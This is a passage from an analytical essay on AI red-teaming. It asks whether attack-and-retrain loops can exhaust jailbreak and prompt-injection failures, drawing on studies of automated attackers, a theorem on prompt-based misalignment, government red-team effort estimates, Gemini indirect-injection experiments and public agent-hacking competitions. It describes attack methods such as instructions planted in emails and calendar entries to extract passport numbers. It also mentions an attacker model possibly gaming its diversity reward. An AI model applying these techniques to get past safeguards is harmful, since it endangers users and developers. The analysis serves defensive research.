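$$R_b = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_b}{\max_c g_c}\right)$$

Suppose half of an archive sits in one cell, 100 other cells share the rest equally, and 19 cells are empty. The entropy is then about 3.0, and a cell gets a bonus if it holds less than 5 percent of the archive. The table gives exact values for an archive of 400 attacks and one of 4,000, the largest that Yu and colleagues allow.

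| Cell | Gain, 400 attacks | Bonus, 400 attacks | Gain, 4,000 attacks | Bonus, 4,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| Sparse (0.5 percent of the archive) | 0.0052 | 0.52 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| Crowded (half of the archive) | −0.0057 | 0 | −0.0006 | 0 |

The raw gain from an attack in an empty cell falls by more than 80% as the archive grows, but the bonus stays at 1. Yu and colleagues halve the bonus for failed attacks, so in the larger archive a failed attack in an empty cell earns a bonus of 0.5, more than the 0.36 for a successful attack in a sparse cell. The successful attack also earns the reward for beating the defender.

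The attacker declares the cell for each of its attacks, so it could game the reward by naming an empty cell and writing an attack that belongs in another. An independent classifier placed a few attacks in a different cell from the one declared, but their average bonus was no higher than that of the other attacks, which suggests that the attacker wasn't doing this.

### What the bonus changed

With the bonus, the archive covered 89 percent of the grid's cells by step 100 and all of them by step 200 of 300. Without it, coverage stayed at about 35 percent, or 42 cells, throughout. The attacker had started from examples spread roughly evenly over the ten styles, so it must have abandoned many styles it could already use.

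The grid had little effect by itself. When Yu and colleagues added it to MAGIC without the bonus, the success rate of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts against the defender fell only from 19.8 to 19.3 percent. In their own system, adding the bonus lowered the rate from 15.0 to 6.8 percent. Describing the grid in a defender's instructions also made almost no difference.

Covering nearly all of the grid wasn't enough to produce a strong defender either. When Yu and colleagues skipped the attacker's initial training on worked examples, the attacker still covered 95 percent of the grid by the end. But 30.1 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against the resulting defender, over four times as many as in the full system. A weak attacker can fill every cell with poor attacks, and the defender learns little from resisting them.

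All these figures come from single training runs, scored by the same judge that supplied the training reward. When WildGuard, which was not used in training, judged the full system instead, the rate was 25.7 percent rather than 6.8. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates in their main results don't hold under a different judge, but report that their defender still did better than MAGIC's.

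Tests with outside attackers avoid most of this problem. The table gives success rates against versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the first six rows, GPT-4o judged replies to 320 harmful requests. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly based on the target's answers. AutoDAN evolves prompts by selection and mutation, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies as it runs. X-Teaming spreads its attack over a conversation.

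| Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

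Yu and colleagues' defender does best in every row, but several of its leads over MAGIC's defender are only a handful of requests. Among the first six rows, only the gaps for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are too large to explain easily by chance. The lead was wider on two other base models, averaging 6.9 and 11.3 percentage points over the six attackers. Yu and colleagues didn't run these tests on a version without the bonus, so some of the lead may come from replaying old attacks.

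The varied attacker also worked well against unfamiliar models. Yu and colleagues tested each attacker on four models it had not trained against, where an untrained attacker succeeded 33 percent of the time. Their varied attacker succeeded 63 percent of the time halfway through training and 68 percent at the end. MAGIC's attacker fell from 44 percent to 14 percent between the same two points, ending well below the untrained attacker. It had trained against a defender that kept learning, so that kind of training doesn't guarantee an attacker that works on other models.

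Yu and colleagues' final attacker succeeded on only 5.3 percent of requests against its own defender, as judged by GPT-4o, but AutoDAN-Turbo broke the same defender on 43 percent. AutoDAN-Turbo had many tries at each request and the loop's attacker had one, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They still clearly show that the defender had many failures left, though a developer who looked only at results from inside the loop might think the search was nearly over.

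### Filling a list without extending it

Rewarding an attacker for covering a fixed list of attack types can't add new types to the list. Yu and colleagues' archive had no empty cells after step 200, so for the last third of training the bonus could only even out the counts across cells, and the attacker still lost reward for declaring an unlisted style. Full coverage of the grid is therefore no evidence about attacks its designers didn't think of, which are the subject of premise 4.

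Training on a full list of attacks might still prepare a defender for attacks that aren't on it. The results for AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming partly support this, although both attackers often succeeded.

Attackers that build their own lists of strategies answer the objection better. AutoDAN-Turbo saves strategies it discovers on one request and tries them on later ones. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with known attacks, stored as reusable skills, and uses its record of failures to refine and combine them. According to Yu and colleagues, several of the evolved skills worked on new requests and new target models without further adjustment. *DARWIN* adds to its pool by discovering, altering and combining strategies.

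*DARWIN* provides the best evidence that a growing list helps the defender. When the list grew, attack families left out of training succeeded only about half as often as when it stayed fixed. Shang and colleagues found a much smaller and less certain benefit from their growing archive. The value of a longer list probably depends on what is added. Combining two known tricks lengthens the list, but a defender that already resists both may learn nothing from the combination.

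*ReSI* offers further evidence from outside attacks, because its three attackers include DARWIN and JailbreakSkill, along with MAGIC. In each round, the system trains trial versions of the model, varying the source of the attacks and the training method. It keeps the version with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as before. The search ends after three rounds or when no version qualifies. X-Teaming was not used to train the versions or choose between them. The table gives its success rate on 159 harmful behaviours.

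| Model | Before | Trained with MAGIC | Trained with ReSI | Updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 3 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | – | 43.4% | 1 |

On average, the rate fell from 86 to 31 percent, a far larger drop than Yu and colleagues achieved with X-Teaming on their smaller model. But this is weak evidence that varied strategies caused the drop. The system also chose among training methods, and that choice may matter more than the attacks. For Qwen, training against MAGIC alone worked equally well. Safin's single update used prompts from an existing collection, not from the three attackers, so newly discovered strategies did not contribute to its improvement.

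A pilot comparison for Qwen comes closer to isolating the effect of the attack source, since the training method and budget stayed the same. The researchers tested the model with H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's written reasoning. It succeeded on 8 of 50 requests (16 percent) after training on JailbreakSkill's attacks and on 15 of 50 (30 percent) after training on MAGIC's. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers also used H-CoT to choose between versions of the model, so its final H-CoT scores aren't independent evidence. They don't report the number of strategies in any round.

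Researchers could directly test whether an attacker can extend its list by removing a known strategy, such as role-play, from everything it starts with and checking whether it still finds that strategy. Language models' training data includes descriptions of role-play jailbreaks, so success would show only that the attacker can go beyond its instructions, not that it can invent something new to the field. Failure would be more informative, because an attacker that can't recover a famous strategy is unlikely to find an unknown one. If an attacker did find a missing style, developers could add it to a grid like Yu and colleagues', where the first successful attack in each new cell would earn the full bonus.

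## Whether attacks run out or only cost more

An attacker that keeps adding strategies to its list might eventually run out of new ones. Premise 5 is that new kinds of failure run out, or that those left are too rare or take too much effort to find to matter. There are several arguments that they never run out. The evidence that developers and government testers publish is mostly about how much effort it takes to find failures, so it bears on the second half of the premise.

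### Three ways for the search to end

After months of attacks, people may no longer get any insults through the chat filter. Testing still can't show that the filter would catch every insult, because nobody can try every possible message. A mathematical proof could, but Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that such worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

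Some failures may remain but be too rare to appear in ordinary use. If one message in a billion exposes a failure and users send a million messages a day, the developers can expect to wait almost three years for one. That may be good enough when nobody is trying to cause a failure, but attackers don't choose their messages at random. Redwood's filter let through about two injuries per 100,000 ordinary sentences, yet contractors needed 26 minutes to find a successful attack.

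The remaining possibility is that a determined attacker could find a failure, but only with more effort than any likely attacker would make. Whether that is true depends on the attackers as much as on the filter. Even if the filter stays the same, it can stop being true overnight if someone posts a working attack online or builds a tool that makes searching easier.

### When a high cost is enough

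Suppose each attempt costs an attacker an amount $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. The first success then takes $1/p$ attempts on average and costs $c/p$. If the attacker can use the attack $m$ times before the developers block it, and gains $g$ each time, it is worth looking for when

$$m\,g > \frac{c}{p}.$$

A scammer might plant instructions in emails that an AI assistant reads, and gain $2 from each victim. If each attempt costs five cents and one in 200 works, finding a working attack costs $10 on average. With 1,000 victims before the developers block it, the attack earns $2,000. Retraining that makes success 100 times rarer raises the cost to $1,000, which still leaves a profit. If the developers also learn to block attacks after 100 victims, the attack earns only $200 and is no longer worth finding. When each use does limited harm and the attacker wants money, making attacks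 expensive to find and blocking them quickly can be enough protection.

The calculation changes when one success is already too many, as with usable instructions for a weapon. Blocking the attack afterwards doesn't undo the harm, so what matters is the total effort of everyone who might try. If finding a success takes $T$ hours on average, and all attackers together spend $H$ hours, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about

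$$1 - e^{-H/T}.$$

If $T$ is seven hours, 20 hours of combined effort gives a 94 percent chance of a success. To keep the chance below 1 percent against 1,000 hours of effort, $T$ would have to be about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. The formula assumes that every hour of effort is equally likely to succeed, but a few unusually skilled attackers would raise the chance.

### A prompt for every behaviour that remains

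Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training can't remove every failure unless it removes the bad behaviour completely. They treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small but, they assume, not zero.

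A prompt changes the shares, because a model continues text in keeping with what came before. Suppose an attacker writes sentences typical of the ill-behaved source. On average, each one raises the odds that the text comes from that source by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easily one can tell the two sources apart. After $n$ sentences, the odds are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, and they pass even once $n$ exceeds $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$, however small $\alpha$ was. The full theorem guarantees that a successful prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

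$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed gap between the model's average behaviour and that of the ill-behaved source.

The required length grows very slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 from experiments with Meta's LLaMA models. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, $\beta$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, about five sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than one and a half sentences. Generating 16 replies and showing only the best adds about half a sentence.

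They also tested the idea on Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, then prompted the ordinary safety-trained version with the copy's sentences. After roughly three sentences, the safety-trained version began to behave like the copy, as the theory predicted. The copy was only a stand-in for one of the model's supposed sources, because nobody knows how to separate a real model into them.

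Critics can question that separation, because the theorem requires an ill-behaved source that stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues also describe their mixture as one choice of model among several. The theorem covers a frozen model on its own, without a separate filter for prompts or replies. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might help, but with $\beta$ at 5, the theorem still guarantees a successful prompt of 1,000 sentences or fewer unless $\alpha$ is below about $e^{-5000}$.

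A more serious limit for premise 5 is that the theorem is about individual prompts, not kinds of attack. Every prompt in the proof uses the same strategy of imitating the ill-behaved source at length. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that retraining can remove every failing input, but it leaves open whether attackers will ever run out of strategies. It also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes, since a short prompt may exist but be hard to find.

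### Combinations of known tactics

Attackers might also keep finding new attacks by combining tactics they already know. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes jailbreak tactics that researchers collected from real chatbot conversations, first by hand and then with GPT-4. Ordinary users often combined tactics, and the most common tactics made up only a small fraction of the total.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in attacks from a public competition in attacking AI agents. They grouped the more than 150,000 labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then into 27 strategies. Attempts used four strategies on average. There are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies from 27, so a team that tested 100 combinations a day would need almost six months to try each one once.

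Most of those combinations may exploit the same few weaknesses. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an automated system that combines tactics. Its successful attacks on a Llama 3 model fell into nine families of tactics, though this count could miss rare ones because each group needed at least 15 members. In the competition, one template with minimal changes worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. In a follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how language models in general learn to follow instructions.

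If so, one good repair could stop thousands of combinations. But these results show only that different models fail on the same attacks. Nobody retrained a model on one group of attacks and checked which of the others stopped working. KataGo had to learn its defence against each form of the cyclic attack almost from scratch. There are surely far fewer than 17,550 kinds of attack, but stopping them all could still take more than 27 repairs.

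### New abilities and new routes

Developers also create opportunities for attackers whenever they give a model something new to do. For example, if an agent reads anything besides its user's messages, attackers can plant instructions in that material. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which planted instructions succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct messages to the agent.

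The later competition included agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving a mouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 16.2 percent of the attacks in this setting, compared with 8.9 percent when it used tools through text. The organisers couldn't run the screen scenarios on DeepSeek V3.1 because it doesn't accept images.

In the bookkeeping for repeated rounds, new abilities add a term $a_t$ for the failure modes that arrive with them:

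$$K_{t+1} = K_t - r_t + b_t + a_t$$

As long as developers keep adding abilities, the number of open failure modes may never settle at zero, even if every repair works.

Developers can reduce this supply, though, by restricting what an agent may read or do. A new route may also lead to an old weakness. According to Shi and colleagues, models follow planted instructions because they can't always distinguish instructions from data, and the same weakness could matter whether the instructions arrive in an email, a calendar entry or a web page. But the most successful strategies in the later competition differed between text tools, coding and screen use. Only one was in the top three for more than one setting, so a repair learned in one setting may give little protection in another.

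### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds an estimate these arguments lack, of how much effort the next attack takes, measured in hours of expert work. The Institute, a government body, stress-tests safeguards in partnership with leading developers. In every system it has tested, it has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests.

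An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one system to give answers about biological misuse. On another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

This is about a fortyfold rise in effort, but the two figures don't describe one model before and after retraining. The UK AI Security Institute links the progress to several changes by developers, including safety training, live monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. The figures also measure different tasks, since one is the time needed to look up a known attack and the other is the time needed to invent one. Blocking a single published attack could therefore account for much of the difference, even if the newer system were no harder to beat with a new attack.

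Progress was also uneven. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Strong protection may have spread beyond biology, but this is one attack on one product.

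Expert hours can overstate the effort an attack takes in practice. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so seven hours spread over 1,000 requests is about 25 seconds each. Experts can also automate their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But the Institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours, and a jailbroken model's answers may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. Needing seven hours will put off a casual user, though by the formula for a single success, it won't stop a group of experts getting an answer from the model.

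The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes known attacks from new ones and reports that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. It doesn't report how many new kinds of attack were found per hour in each round. The Institute has no model to sell, but it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and has an interest in showing that its testing improves their safeguards.

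### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much retraining raises the cost of attacks that use planted instructions. They simulated an assistant that reads an email or calendar invitation written by an attacker. An attack succeeded if the assistant passed on private information, such as the user's passport number. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of three automated attackers succeeded on more than 70 percent of test conversations in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

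The researchers then added thousands of generated attacks to Gemini 2.5's training. On 1,799 stored test prompts, the success rate of old attacks fell from 92 percent against Gemini 2.0 to 18 percent against Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded much more often. The table gives each attacker's best success rate at stealing a passport number, with the number of queries it used in brackets.

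| Setting and attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent. Beam search, which relies on strings of random text, almost stopped working. But TAP, which writes attacks in ordinary language, still extracted the number in nearly every calendar conversation, using half as many queries as before. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the protection transferred unevenly.

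The query counts are only a rough guide to the effort an attack takes, because each corresponds to a different success rate. Gemini 2.5 was also a newer and more capable model. Shi and colleagues think this added capability partly offset the benefit of the training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

In the hardest case, a written warning against revealing private information gave more protection than the training did. TAP's success rate in the calendar setting was 10.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5 with both the warning and the training. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to send their details to someone they trust.

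The experiment measured success and queries, but the researchers didn't sort the new attacks by strategy to see whether they differed in kind from the old ones. All the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in presenting Gemini as secure, but they published the result that undercuts their most favorable figure. They also warned that the stored attacks alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini's robustness. They consider listing every possible attack intractable, so they aim to make attacks harder and more expensive.

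### OpenAI's advantage over outside attackers

The automated attacker that OpenAI used to harden its browser agent could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI didn't publish how many new strategies the attacker found or how often its attacks succeeded before and after retraining, so outsiders can't judge whether each update takes more searching than the last.

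OpenAI gives a reason to think a developer could stay ahead of attackers even if attacks never run out. Its automated attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outsiders, and can use far more computing power than most outsiders have. If, for example, a search that cost OpenAI $1,000 would cost an outsider $50,000, OpenAI could find and defend against many attacks before anyone else could afford to discover them.

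This advantage applies only to attacks that OpenAI's own attacker is likely to try. An outsider with an unfamiliar idea may find a way in with little effort, and better language models will also help outsiders build stronger automated attackers. OpenAI plans to feed the techniques it sees outsiders using into its loop. This would shorten the time an attack stays useful but wouldn't prevent its first use. OpenAI also sells the agent, and its account is partly meant to reassure customers.

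### Attempts and successes in public competitions

The two competitions provide much larger samples. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs a public red-teaming platform, held both with support from government institutes and developers.

| | March–April 2025 | Later competition, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
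| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, the prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the value of participants' time. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded in each, but the tasks were too different for the similar rates to show a lack of progress. In the later competition, attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user.

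In the later competition, one attempt in 12 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. No attempt against Opus succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. But the 12,000 attempts averaged only about 320 per scenario, so the true success rate in those scenarios could still be nearly 1 percent. Real attackers would probably need more attempts, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause. However, participants had to succeed with a single message, and a real attacker might have several.

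For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. If participants had been running out of attacks, successes per attempt should have fallen. But nobody retrained the models during the competition, so participants could keep using whatever worked. Several models started to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective template and reused it. Four of the five most widely effective templates each came from a single person.

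The steady success rate is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The final list of 27 strategies counts kinds of attack, but only for the competition as a whole. A record of when each strategy first appeared would show whether new ones were becoming rarer, and would provide the counts needed to estimate how many kinds remain unseen.

Layered defences can stop most participants while letting the best ones through. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. About 98 percent of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. These solve rates also measure how hard the tasks were, not whether the attacks were new. A defence that stops two thirds of players would deter many petty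 scammers, but it would be useless where even one successful attack is unacceptable.

The organisers of all three contests have an interest in showing that AI systems need testing. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker that developers use to evaluate their models. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, co-wrote the later study, and their companies benefit from a good ranking. Hiding the models' names from participants reduced the risk of bias in the attacks.

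According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its competition on planted instructions six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Developers receive the successful attacks on their own models and can train on them before the next competition, so the series works like an industry-wide loop of attack and retraining. But the organisers plan to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which makes it hard to tell whether a lower success rate comes from better defences or harder tasks. Repeating a few scenarios in every competition and labelling the strategies that beat each new model would help tell these explanations apart.
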